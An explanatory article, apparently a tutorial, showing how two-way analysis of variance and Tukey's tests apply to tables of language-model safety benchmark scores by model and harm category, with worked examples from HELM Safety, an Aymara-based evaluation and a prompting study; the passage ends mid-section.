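# Analysis of variance for comparing the safety scores of language models across harm categories

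## What does a table of safety scores contain, and what can one ask of it?

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of measurements among its possible sources. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s for farm trials, where yields differ because of fertiliser, soil and unknown causes. Researchers can also apply it to safety benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, many of them requests for help with something harmful. Evaluators put the questions to several models and publish a table with a row for each model, a column for each kind of harm and a percentage in each cell. The percentages differ between models and between kinds of harm, and some of the variation is due to chance. Two-way ANOVA, named for its two factors, model and kind of harm, is a way to separate these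 three sources of variation.

### From single responses to a table

Such a table is built from records, each containing one model's response to one prompt and a judge's label for that response, safe (1) or unsafe (0). The judge may be a person, a rule or another language model. Each prompt belongs to a harm category, a group of prompts about one kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "hazard" for harm and "test item" for prompt. Its benchmark, from a consortium of industry and academic members, had 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories.

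Each cell in the table averages a model's records for one harm category. If a model gave safe responses to 84 of 100 fraud prompts, its fraud cell holds a safety score of 84. The row mean is the average of a model's cells, the figure usually reported in headlines, and the column mean is the average of a category's cells over all models. Each averaging step loses information. A cell of 84 doesn't show which 16 prompts got unsafe responses, or whether another model failed on the same 16.

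HELM Safety is a real example. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, introduced it at Stanford in November 2024 as a bundle of five existing benchmarks, which they ran on 24 models:

- HarmBench: harmful requests, for instance about cybercrime or chemical weapons.
- SimpleSafetyTests: short, blunt requests of the "How can I make a bomb?" kind.
- BBQ: multiple-choice questions that tempt a model into a social stereotype.
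- AnthropicRedTeam: attacks taken from conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful replies.
- XSTest: harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that only sound bad, such as how to kill a docker process (that is, stop a running program).

Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, for a later version of HELM Safety, lists 400 prompts and 81 models, which gives 32,400 records for one column of the table. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *BBQ* pages list 450, 100, 995 and 999 prompts for the other columns. The five columns together have about 238,000 records, which averaging reduces to 405 cells.

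The overall HELM score is the plain mean of the five benchmark scores, regardless of how many prompts each benchmark contains. One SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore carries 1/5 × 1/100 of the total, or 0.2%, while one BBQ question carries about 0.02%. Helping with one more request to build a bomb lowers a model's score about as much as picking ten more wrong answers about stereotypes. That weighting may be right, but it follows from the number of prompts in each benchmark.

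The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the results of six models on 3 November 2025. In percentages, with plain averages of the rounded cells in the margins, they were:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 98.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97.0 |
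| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 91.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 99 | 93 | 98 | 97 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 86.6 |
| Grok-4 | 40 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 83.8 |
| Column mean | 68.0 | 97.7 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 91.3 |

Almost all the variation in the table is in the HarmBench column, where scores span 58 points. No other column spans more than 8. Without HarmBench, the row means would range from 94.8 to 98.3, and Gemini would trail GPT-5 by a quarter of a point instead of nearly seven points.

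The columns are also less alike than they look. Each is a benchmark, and most mix several kinds of harm. BBQ counts correct answers, XSTest penalises needless refusals as well as harmful help, and SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam keep intermediate ratings between 0 and 1. A HELM score is therefore only loosely the percentage of responses that a judge labels safe.

Recomputing a table's averages before any statistical analysis can reveal errors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a BBQ score of 0.00 and an average of 0.87. That average matches the mean of the other four scores; with a true zero included, it would be 0.70. The zero most likely marks a missing or failed run, and an analyst who treated it as a measurement would find a large weakness that probably does not exist. The same report gives the model an average of 0.77 on another benchmark,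 AIR-Bench, which is impossible under any weighting because its four category scores lie between 0.81 and 0.85.

Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, Stanford CRFM has added no new evaluations to the HELM leaderboards since 1 June 2026. The tables are still useful as worked examples, but less useful as a guide to current models.

A reader can put three questions to a table of this kind:

- Do the models differ on average, over all the categories?
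- Do the categories differ on average, over all the models?
- Does the difference between models depend on the category, perhaps so much that their order changes?

### Spread, error and chance in a table of nine cells

The terms are easier to learn from a small example. Suppose evaluators give three hypothetical models 100 prompts in each of three harm categories, and a judge labels every response.

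| Parallel rows | Violence | Fraud | Privacy | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 90 | 78 | 88 |
| Model B | 90 | 84 | 72 | 82 |
| Model C | 84 | 78 | 66 | 76 |
| Column mean | 90 | 84 | 72 | 82 |

The *mean* of all nine cells, called the grand mean, is 82. The *variance* measures how far numbers scatter around their mean. The row means 88, 82 and 76 differ from 82 by 6, 0 and −6. The squares of these differences sum to 72, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of row means, gives a variance of 36. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 6 points, and is in the same units as the scores.

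The *standard error* of an average is how far it would typically land from its true value because the evaluators used this particular sample of prompts. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values differ from one another. Model B's 84 on fraud, for example, comes from 100 labels, each zero or one, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} \approx 0.37$. Dividing this by the square root of the number of prompts gives the standard error of their mean, $0.37/\sqrt{100}$, or 3.7 points. With 400 prompts, the labels would be just as scattered, but the standard error would fall to 1.8 points.

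A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the interval around 84 runs from 77 to 91. If the evaluators repeated the exercise many times with fresh fraud prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the score that an endless supply of such prompts would yield. This method is unreliable for scores close to 0 or 100, where safety scores tend to fall.

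On fraud, A scores 90 and B scores 84. The *null hypothesis* is that there is no real difference between them and the six-point gap is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. The standard error of the gap is 4.7 points and the p-value is about 0.21, so two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison out of five. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally safe, so it is not a 21% probability that they are, though people often read it that way.

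The row means of A and B, 88 and 82, are also six points apart, but each rests on 300 prompts. The standard error of that gap is 2.8 points, its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 11.6, and the p-value is about 0.035. So the same six points are unremarkable in one column and hard to put down to luck over the whole row. (This arithmetic treats all responses as independent, although both models answered the same prompts; a proper choice of error term has to deal with that.)

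Many gaps on real leaderboards are similarly doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are 0.8 points apart in the HELM table, and the same rough arithmetic with the later version's prompt counts gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. That evidence is too weak to rank one above the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and suggests that the benchmarks may be too coarse to separate the leaders.

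### Main effects and interactions

A *main effect* is a difference that remains after averaging over the other factor. In the invented table, the models' means differ from the overall mean of 82 by +6, 0 and −6, and these deviations are the main effect of models. The main effect of categories is +8, +2 and −10. Every cell equals 82 plus the deviations for its model and category, so model A scores 82 + 6 − 10 = 78 on privacy. On a graph with the categories along the bottom and a line for each model, the three lines are parallel and six points apart.

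Here is another set of results for the same three models:

| Crossing rows | Violence | Fraud | Privacy | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 98 | 68 | 88 |
| Model B | 90 | 84 | 72 | 82 |
| Model C | 82 | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Column mean | 90 | 84 | 72 | 82 |

All the means in the margins are the same as before, so a leaderboard that prints only averages would look identical. But model A, the best on violence and fraud, is now the worst on privacy, and the lines on the graph cross. The part of a cell that the row mean and the column mean together do not predict is the *interaction*:

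$$\text{interaction} = \text{cell} - \text{row mean} - \text{column mean} + \text{grand mean}$$

For model A on privacy, this gives 68 − 88 − 72 + 82 = −10. In the parallel table, the same sum is zero in every cell.

An interaction exists whenever the gap between models changes from one category to the next, even if their rows never cross. In the HELM table GPT-5 never scores below Grok-4, but its lead is 58 points on HarmBench and zero on XSTest. The evidence for a changing gap can also be much stronger than the evidence for a reversed order. In the crossing table A leads C by 28 points on fraud and trails by 8 on privacy. That swing of 36 points is about four and a half times its standard error, but the 8-point reversal alone is only 1.3 times its standard error, so A and C might well be equals on privacy. The data therefore support the conclusion that A's advantage disappears on privacy,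 but not that C is safer there.

Rows do cross in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports eight models' scores on AIR-Bench, which has four broad risk categories. GPT-5 scored 98 on system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81, but Claude led 88 to 83 on content safety. System and operational risks were GPT-5's strongest category and the weakest for each of the other seven models. GPT-5 led Claude 93 to 90 overall, but that lead is a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about harmful content.

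*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), by contrast, applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain many correlated scores, to safe/unsafe labels on the MultiJail dataset. It reports one dominant trait, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37, and strong correlations between harm categories. On such prompts, a model that does well in one category tends to do well in the rest, so its average score loses less information. The paper allows for leftover gaps in specific harm types, and correlation does not measure the size of gaps. Scores in two categories can correlate almost perfectly even if one model leads another by 2 points in the first and 30 in the second. The effect of category therefore has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

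The scope of these conclusions depends on what the rows, columns and prompts represent. A factor is *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the levels tested, as when a buyer must choose among models A, B and C. It is *random* if the levels represent a wider set, as when 100 fraud prompts represent all the fraud requests users might type.

### Why not simply compare every pair?

A *t-test* compares two means by dividing their difference by its standard error, much like the comparisons above. Testing every pair of models in each column of the small table would take nine tests. When there is no real difference, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so nine independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Larger tables need many more tests. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers 20 models in 10 categories, which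 makes 190 pairs in each category and 1,900 tests in all. If all the models were equally safe, about 95 of those tests would still be significant.

A stricter threshold would fix the false alarms, but it would make real differences even harder to detect, since each test already uses only a small part of the data. The six-point gap between A and B, for example, did not show in the fraud column and appeared only in the full rows.

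Separate tests also give a misleading picture of interaction. In the parallel table, A leads C by exactly 12 points in every category, but testing each category separately gives p-values of about 0.004 for violence, 0.02 for fraud and 0.06 for privacy. Someone who checked only for significance at the 0.05 level would report that A is safer than C on violence and fraud but not on privacy, even though the gap is the same in all three. The p-values differ because scores nearer the middle of the scale are noisier, which makes the same 12 points harder to distinguish from chance. Finding out whether a gap differs between categories requires testing the difference between the gaps directly. Analysis of variance provides that test, along with a single test for the models and a single test for the categories, all using the whole table.

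## How does two-way analysis of variance divide up the scores?

In two-way analysis of variance, each score is a sum of five parts. For model $i$ in harm category $j$,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the model, $\beta_j$ the effect of the category, $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ the interaction between them, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the error, which is the part of that cell's score due to chance. In the crossing table above, Model A's privacy score of 68 is 82 + 6 − 10 − 10, where the final −10 is interaction and error together. From this cell alone, we can't tell whether A really is weak on privacy or these 100 prompts happened to suit it badly.

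### Sums of squares and F ratios

Fisher set out the calculation in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* in 1925. It works because the squares of the parts add up. Take a table of $I$ models and $J$ categories with a score in every cell, and write $\bar y$ for the grand mean, $\bar y_{i\cdot}$ for a row mean and $\bar y_{\cdot j}$ for a column mean. Then

$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y)^2 = J\sum_i(\bar y_{i\cdot}-\bar y)^2 + I\sum_j(\bar y_{\cdot j}-\bar y)^2 + \sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_{i\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot j}+\bar y)^2$$

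The left side is the total *sum of squares*, and the right side contains the sums of squares for models, categories and what remains in the cells.

In the crossing table, the squared model deviations sum to 72. Each row has three cells, so the sum of squares for models is 3 × 72 = 216. The category deviations are 8, 2 and −10, and their squares sum to 168. Each category also has three cells, so the sum of squares for categories is 3 × 168 = 504. The leftovers are 2, 8 and −10 for model A, all zero for B, and −2, −8 and 10 for C, and their squares sum to 336. The parallel table has the same sums of squares for models and categories, but its leftovers are all zero.

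These sums can't be compared directly, because some contain more freely varying numbers than others. The three model deviations must sum to zero, so only two can vary freely. The number of free values is called the *degrees of freedom*, which is $I-1$ for models, $J-1$ for categories and $(I-1)(J-1)$ for the leftovers. Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*.

| Crossing table | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
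|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 216 | 2 | 108 |
| Categories | 504 | 2 | 252 |
| Interaction and error | 336 | 4 | 84 |
| Total | 1,056 | 8 | |

An *F ratio* is the mean square for one source divided by a mean square for error. If the source has no real effect, both mean squares estimate the same chance variation, and F is near 1. A large F is evidence of a real effect, and its p-value depends on the degrees of freedom of both mean squares.

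If the evaluators still have the 900 labels behind the nine cells, they can estimate the chance variation directly. A cell with 68 safe responses out of 100 has a sampling variance of 68 × 32 / 99, or about 22 squared points, and the average over the nine cells is 13.7. Dividing the leftover mean square of 84 by 13.7 gives F = 6.1. With no interaction, F would exceed 2.4 only one time in twenty, so the interaction is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Dividing the mean square for models by 13.7 gives F = 7.9.

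Now suppose the analyst has only the nine percentages. The only available denominator is then the interaction mean square, 84, so F for models drops to 108/84, or 1.3, when significance requires 6.9. The scores are the same in both analyses, but this one treats the interaction as noise. An analyst working from a published table of percentages often has to do this.

### What the calculation assumes

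The p-value for an F ratio is correct if the errors are independent, have the same variance in every cell and follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Safety scores fit none of these conditions perfectly, and they fit some worse than others.

Normality is the least important assumption here, because a mean square pools many cells and moderate departures from a normal distribution have little effect on a comparison of averages. The assumption of equal variance matters more, because scores close to 100% have hardly any room to vary.

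The assumption of independence needs the most thought. When every model answers the same fraud prompts, one badly worded prompt can lower the whole fraud column. Two-way analysis includes any shift shared by all the models in the category effect, but it doesn't account for quirks that only some models share. Related models from one developer probably fail on many of the same prompts, so a table containing three of them has less independent information than its number of rows suggests.

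The table must also be complete for the sums of squares to add up to the total. If a model has no score in the hardest category, its row mean covers only easier categories, and the model looks safer than it is. An analyst can still fit the five-part equation by regression, which estimates each model's effect after allowing for the categories it missed, but can no longer rely on simple row means.

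### Twenty models in ten categories

Contreras used Aymara AI, a tool made by the startup Aymara. The tool writes adversarial prompts from a written safety policy and labels the responses as safe or unsafe. Contreras used ten policies, one for each harm category, with 25 prompts per category. The 20 commercially available models answered the prompts between 21 May and 9 June 2025. An automated check found inconsistent labelling on 24 prompts, which Contreras removed. That left 226 prompts, with 20 to 25 in each category, and 4,520 labelled responses. On a 5% sample, the tool's labels matched a human rater's 93% of the time.

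The grand mean was 73.2. Model means ranged from 86.2 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4 for Cohere's Command R. Category means varied much more, from 95.7 for misinformation to 24.3 for privacy and impersonation.

Contreras tested these differences with two *one-way* analyses of variance, which have a single factor each. The analysis of models treated each model's ten category scores as observations of that model and found F(19, 180) = 1.68, p = 0.04. Here 19 is one less than the number of models, and 180 is the number of scores (200) minus the number of model means (20). The analysis of categories treated each category's 20 model scores as observations of that category and found F(9, 190) = 37.37, p < 0.001.

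A significant F for models is evidence that they are not all equal, but it does not identify which ones differ. For that, Contreras used *Tukey's honestly significant difference* (HSD), a method for comparing every pair of means without the flood of false alarms that separate t-tests produce. John Tukey's idea was to ask how far apart the highest and lowest of $k$ means would fall if nothing but chance separated them. With 20 equal models that range is wide, simply because there are 20 chances to be lucky or unlucky. The threshold is

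$$\text{HSD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{MS_{\text{error}}}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of scores in each mean and $q$ comes from a table that lists, for each number of means and degrees of freedom, the range that chance exceeds 5% of the time. For 20 models $q$ is about 5.1. Any two means further apart than the HSD count as different, and the probability of even one false alarm among all 190 pairs is about 5%.

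In the one-way analysis, the threshold is about 41 points. The best and worst models are only 34 points apart, so no pair reaches it, as Contreras found. Contreras attributes this to the small sample of ten scores per model and suggests that a larger evaluation would make the differences detectable.

Most of the spread in a model's scores comes from differences between the categories, which are the same for all the models. Almost all of them did badly on privacy and well on misinformation. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, scored 45.5 on privacy and impersonation and 100 in at least one other category. A one-way analysis treats that spread as random scatter around the model's mean of 86.2.

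### The same scores with both factors in the analysis

Contreras did not report a two-way analysis, but the published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate one. The figures from here on come from that calculation, not from the paper, and contain small rounding errors.

The squared deviations of the 20 model means from the overall mean of 73.24 add up to 2,030, and multiplying by the ten categories gives a sum of squares for models of 20,300. The same calculation for the ten category means, multiplying by the 20 models instead, gives 86,000. Squaring each model's standard deviation across categories and multiplying by 9 gives the sum of squares within that model's row. These add up to 114,400 over all 20 rows, and adding the 20,300 between rows gives a total of 134,700. Subtracting the sums of squares for models and categories from this total leaves 28,400.

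| Aymara scores, reconstructed | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 20,300 | 19 | 1,069 | 6.4 |
| Categories | 86,000 | 9 | 9,553 | 58 |
| Residual | 28,400 | 171 | 166 | |
| Total | 134,700 | 199 | | |

Two checks support the reconstruction. Calculating the total from the category standard deviations gives 134,500, within 0.2% of the total from the model standard deviations. The same quantities also reproduce the published one-way results, with F = 1.68 for models and 37.4 for categories.

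F for models rises from 1.68 in the one-way analysis to 6.4 in the two-way analysis, and the p-value falls from 0.04 to far below 0.001. The numerator is 1,069 in both, so F rises only because the denominator, the error mean square, is smaller. The one-way analysis computed its error mean square of 635 from all 114,400 of the scatter within rows, but 86,000 of that, three-quarters, was differences between categories. Removing those differences reduces the error mean square to 166. F for categories also rises, from 37 to 58, because the one-way analysis of categories counted differences between models as error.

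Fisher's farm trials had the same difficulty. Soil varies across a field, so differences in soil add noise to a comparison of fertilisers on scattered plots. Fisher divided the field into blocks of similar soil, put every fertiliser in every block, and removed the differences between blocks before comparing the fertilisers. Harm categories correspond to these blocks. The Aymara evaluation tested every model in every category, so it already had the right design for the better analysis.

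More prompts would have helped the one-way test only slightly. Prompt sampling accounts for at most about 60 of its error mean square of 635 (calculated below). Even with unlimited prompts in the same ten categories, Tukey's threshold would still be about 39 points, larger than the largest gap between models. Contreras was right that more categories would have helped, but the existing 200 scores were enough.

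Category differences account for 64% of the total sum of squares, models for 15% and the residual for 21%. These shares depend heavily on which categories are in the table. The privacy and impersonation category alone contributes 47,900 of the 86,000 sum of squares for categories. Its score is low partly because a strict policy prohibited any content falsely attributed to a real person. One prompt asked for song lyrics supposedly from Adele's next album, and Contreras suggests that developers may see such requests as creative or satirical. A category effect therefore reflects the wording of the policy and the difficulty of the prompts as well as the kind of harm.

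### Which pairs differ

With the smaller error term, Tukey's threshold for two models falls from about 41 points to about 21. Roughly 30 of the 190 pairs are now further apart than that. (The exact count is 31, with another pair so close to the line that rounding could move it across.)

Command R differs significantly from each of the ten highest-scoring models. The top six, which come from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI and score from 83.1 to 86.2, all differ significantly from the bottom three, and some also differ from a few others near the bottom. The top six do not differ significantly from one another. Four models in the middle, Mistral Small, Mistral Large 2, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, do not differ significantly from any other model in the table.

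So the scores support a loose grouping, not a ranking from 1 to 20. The grouping can look inconsistent. Claude Haiku 3.5 scores significantly higher than Command R, but Grok 3 doesn't differ significantly from either. This is normal for pairwise tests, because failing to find a difference between two models is not evidence that they are equal.

Protecting against false alarms raises the threshold for treating two models as different. Tukey's threshold is 21 points, which is appropriate for a reader who scans the whole table and picks out the largest gap. An ordinary t-test with the same residual has a threshold of about 11 points and would suit someone who had planned to compare two particular models before seeing any scores.

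The published comparison of categories contains a mistake. Contreras's full set of pairwise comparisons shows that privacy and impersonation differs significantly from all nine other categories, but the text says it scored significantly worse than all of them except unqualified professional advice and sexually explicit content. The printed means agree with the full set. Unqualified professional advice averaged 53.8, 29.5 points above privacy and impersonation, and the threshold for significance in the one-way analysis was 16.2 points. The gap is also nearly six times its standard error when calculated from only those two categories' standard deviations, so unequal variances don't justify the exception either.

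The paper also describes misinformation, malicious use, and hate speech and bias as a top tier. These three do not differ significantly from one another, but in the published comparisons illegal activities and self-harm do not differ significantly from any of them either. The difference between misinformation and self-harm narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.052. Using the two-way residual lowers the difference that two categories need for significance from 16.2 to about 13 points, and the number of significant pairs rises from 25 to 30 out of 45. Misinformation and self-harm is one of the new pairs.

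### What is in the residual?

Each cell of the Aymara table holds one score, so the residual mean square of 166 combines interaction with chance variation. We can't separate the two using the 200 percentages, because $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ have the same subscripts in the five-part equation.

Knowing how the percentages arose makes it possible to go further. Each is a count of safe responses out of 20 to 25. If a model gives a safe response with probability $p$ and there are $n$ prompts, the sampling variance of its percentage is

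$$100^2 \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

This *binomial* variance differs a good deal between categories. It averages about 28 squared points for malicious use, which had 25 prompts and mostly high scores, and about 112 for unqualified professional advice, which had 20 prompts and scores near the middle of the scale. The average over all ten categories is about 60. The categories' published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate these averages.

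That figure is an upper limit for the chance part of the residual, because the binomial formula also includes the luck of drawing an unusually hard set of prompts. All 20 models faced the same set, so a hard draw lowers the scores in the whole column and goes into the category effect instead of the residual.

Chance thus explains at most 60 of the 166 squared points. If chance explained all of it, the ratio of the two numbers would be near 1 and would exceed about 1.2 only one time in twenty, but the ratio is 2.8. Interaction accounts for at least the other 106 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points. Even after allowing for chance, a model's score in a typical cell is therefore about 10 points above or below what its own average and the category's average would predict.

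Command R's score on misinformation is an example of an interaction. Without one, the predicted score is the model's average plus the misinformation average minus the overall average, or 52.4 + 95.7 − 73.2, which is about 75. The model scored 90.9, about 16 points higher. With 22 prompts, the expected chance variation is roughly 6 to 9 points, depending on which of the two scores is taken as the true level, so the gap is close to or more than twice that variation. Although Command R was the weakest model overall, it was only about 5 points below the average model on misinformation.

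Some of these departures may not reflect a special strength or weakness. The additive prediction for Claude Haiku 3.5 on misinformation is 108.7, but scores cannot exceed 100, so even a perfect score leaves a residual of −8.7. This limit narrows the gap between strong and weak models in easy categories, and the narrowing counts as interaction in the calculation. The interaction in the Aymara scores is real on the percentage scale, but part of it may come from the scale itself.

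### Tukey's test for non-additivity

For tables with one score per cell and no information about the number of prompts, Tukey devised a test that detects one particular form of interaction. It adds a single term to the additive model:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \lambda\,\alpha_i\beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

A full set of interactions would use up all the remaining degrees of freedom. The product $\lambda\,\alpha_i\beta_j$ uses only one, because the row and column means already supply the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s and only $\lambda$ is new. Rearranging shows what it does. The model effect becomes $\alpha_i(1+\lambda\beta_j)$, so the gaps between models stretch or shrink steadily as the categories get easier. A negative $\lambda$ means that the models spread out in hard categories and bunch together in easy ones. The sum of squares for this term, writing $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the observed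 deviations of the row and column means, is

$$SS_\lambda = \frac{\left(\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j y_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_j b_j^2}$$

The analyst subtracts it from the residual sum of squares and compares it with the mean square of what is left.

An ordinary two-way analysis of the rounded scores in the HELM table of six models and five benchmarks leaves a residual sum of squares of 2,010 on 20 degrees of freedom, a mean square of about 100. F for models is only 1.6 (p about 0.2), even though GPT-5 beats Grok-4 by 58 points on one benchmark. Tukey's product term accounts for 1,912 of the 2,010. The remainder has a mean square of about 5, so F for non-additivity is around 370.

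The estimate of $\lambda$ is −0.133. HarmBench is 23.3 points below the grand mean, so the term multiplies the gaps between models there by 1 + 0.133 × 23.3, or about 4.1. GPT-5 and Grok-4 are 14.4 points apart on average, so their predicted gap on HarmBench is 59 points. The observed gap is 58. XSTest is 5.6 points above the grand mean, so the multiplier there is about a quarter. The predicted gap is 4 points, and the observed gap is zero.

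Nearly everything the ordinary analysis had treated as noise was the concentration of differences in the HarmBench column, which is plain without any test. The F ratio of 1.6 was small because those differences inflated its denominator, so it does not show that the six models are equally safe.

Tukey's test misses interactions that don't follow the row and column averages. If two models with equal averages swap places between two equally hard categories, the products $a_i b_j$ don't reflect the swap. The test is also weak in small tables. In the crossing table of three models, the product term accounts for 207 of the leftover 336, but only three degrees of freedom remain to judge it against, and the p-value is about 0.12. When tested with the 900 individual labels, the interaction in the same table was significant at p < 0.001, so keeping the individual responses helps far more than refining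 the analysis of the averages.

Applying the test to the Aymara matrix requires the individual cells, but the published standard deviations indicate how well it would suit the data. The standard deviation of the 20 models' scores is 6.7 points on misinformation, the easiest category, 24.9 on sexually explicit content, where the mean is 60, and 11.4 on privacy and impersonation, the hardest. The test's single product term can describe gaps between models that grow steadily with difficulty, but it fits this rise and fall poorly. A non-significant result would therefore not show that the Aymara scores are additive.

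These standard deviations also cast doubt on the assumption of equal variance, since the largest variance is about 14 times the smallest. The F ratios of 6.4 and 58 are large enough to tolerate this. But Tukey's 21-point threshold is an average over easy and hard material, so when a pair's difference is close to 21 points, we can have little confidence about whether the pair really differs.

### When the second factor is the prompt

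The two-way layout also applies to other comparisons. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions inspired by Buddhist thought make a model's responses safer. They tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 100 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a later MLCommons benchmark, and applied seven prompting techniques to each prompt. One technique left the prompt unchanged, and the others added instructions on emptiness (holding beliefs as provisional), prior relaxation, non-duality, mindfulness, boundless care or a combination of these principles.

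GPT-4o also graded every response from 0 to 100. Responses averaged 59.4 with the unmodified prompts and 74.7 with the combined technique. A one-way analysis of variance gave F = 11.01, p < 0.0001. In Tukey's HSD test, every technique except emptiness scored significantly higher than the unmodified prompts. Emptiness scored 5.2 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

Laukkonen and colleagues used single graded responses as their observations, whereas Contreras used averages of 20 to 25 responses. They describe their groups as independent, and their published means and standard deviations reproduce F = 11.01 if the 700 grades are treated as unrelated observations, with 6 and 693 degrees of freedom. But the grades came from only 100 prompts, each contributing seven, and a prompt that draws a poor response under one technique will often draw a poor one under the others.

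Prompts should therefore be the second factor, in a table of seven techniques by 100 prompts with one grade per cell. The degrees of freedom become 6 for techniques, 99 for prompts and 594 for the residual. Removing the differences between prompts multiplies the error mean square by $1-r$, where $r$ is the average correlation between the grades that the same prompts receive under different techniques. This divides F by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.5 would double F to about 22.

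We can't calculate $r$ from the summary statistics, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to change a conclusion. In the one-way analysis, two techniques must differ by about 6.4 points for the difference to be significant, and this threshold shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-r}$. If $r$ were above roughly one-third, the 5.2-point gain from emptiness would have been significant. Grades of the same harmful prompt may well correlate that strongly, so the finding that emptiness had no significant effect might not hold in a two-way analysis. The finding that the techniques differ is more secure, because a positive correlation can only strengthen it.

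The grades are weighted scores for several qualities, not percentages of safe responses. Harmfulness carried 20% of the weight in the grading instructions, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together carried 40%. Several of the techniques involved explicitly asking GPT-4o for compassion or reflection. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from responses that had more of the requested tone without being less harmful, and no choice of error term can separate the effect of tone from that of reduced harm.

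Laukkonen and colleagues also break the results down by hazard category and describe the combined technique as better than unmodified prompting in all 12. Each category would have about eight prompts if the sample was evenly spread. With so few prompts, and ignoring that the techniques share them, the standard error of a gap between two techniques within a category is about 8 points, half the average gain. The one-way analysis had no interaction term, so it could not test whether the technique helps more with some harms than with others. The individual grades would allow that test, with technique and hazard category as factors and the prompts grouped within their categories.

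## Against which kind of noise should a difference between models be judged?

In the crossing table of three models, F for models was 7.9 when the error term was the sampling variance of the cells and 1.3 when it was the interaction mean square. Only the first ratio is significant, but both calculations are correct because they test different claims.

The evaluators might claim that the models differ on violence, fraud and privacy, the three categories in the table. They could be wrong because of which 100 prompts they happened to use in each category, so the right error term is the variation between prompts within cells. They might also make the broader claim that the models would differ on other harms of this kind. A model that does well on violence and fraud may do badly on the next harm, as model A does on privacy, so this claim could be wrong even with unlimited prompts, and the right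 error term is the model-by-category interaction.

### Expected mean squares

An *expected mean square* is the average value a mean square would have if the evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times. Let $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ be the chance variance of one cell's score, $J$ the number of categories, and $\theta^2_M = \sum_i \alpha_i^2/(I-1)$ the spread of the true model effects. For the interaction, let $\theta^2_{MC}$ be its spread over the tested categories and $\sigma^2_{MC}$ its variance over the wider set of categories they represent.

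| Mean square | Expected value, categories fixed | Expected value, categories random |
|---|---|---|
| Models | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + J\theta^2_M$ | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \sigma^2_{MC} + J\theta^2_M$ |
| Interaction | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \theta^2_{MC}$ | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \sigma^2_{MC}$ |
| Prompts within cells | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ |

An F ratio is valid only if its numerator and denominator have the same expected value when the models do not differ ($\theta^2_M = 0$). The denominator that meets this condition is the prompt variation if the categories are fixed, and the model-by-category interaction if they are random.

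The interaction contributes to the mean square for models only when the categories are random. If the three tested categories are all that matter, the interactions in each row sum to zero by definition and cancel out of the row mean. If the three are a sample of many, a model's strengths and weaknesses in the sample may not cancel, and they shift its row mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2_{MC}/J$. The mean square for models multiplies the variance of the row means by $J$, so the interaction adds $\sigma^2_{MC}$ to it.

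The choice of noise matters a great deal for some tables and little for others. The cell noise given for the two real tables below is a rough estimate from the binomial formula and the number of prompts.

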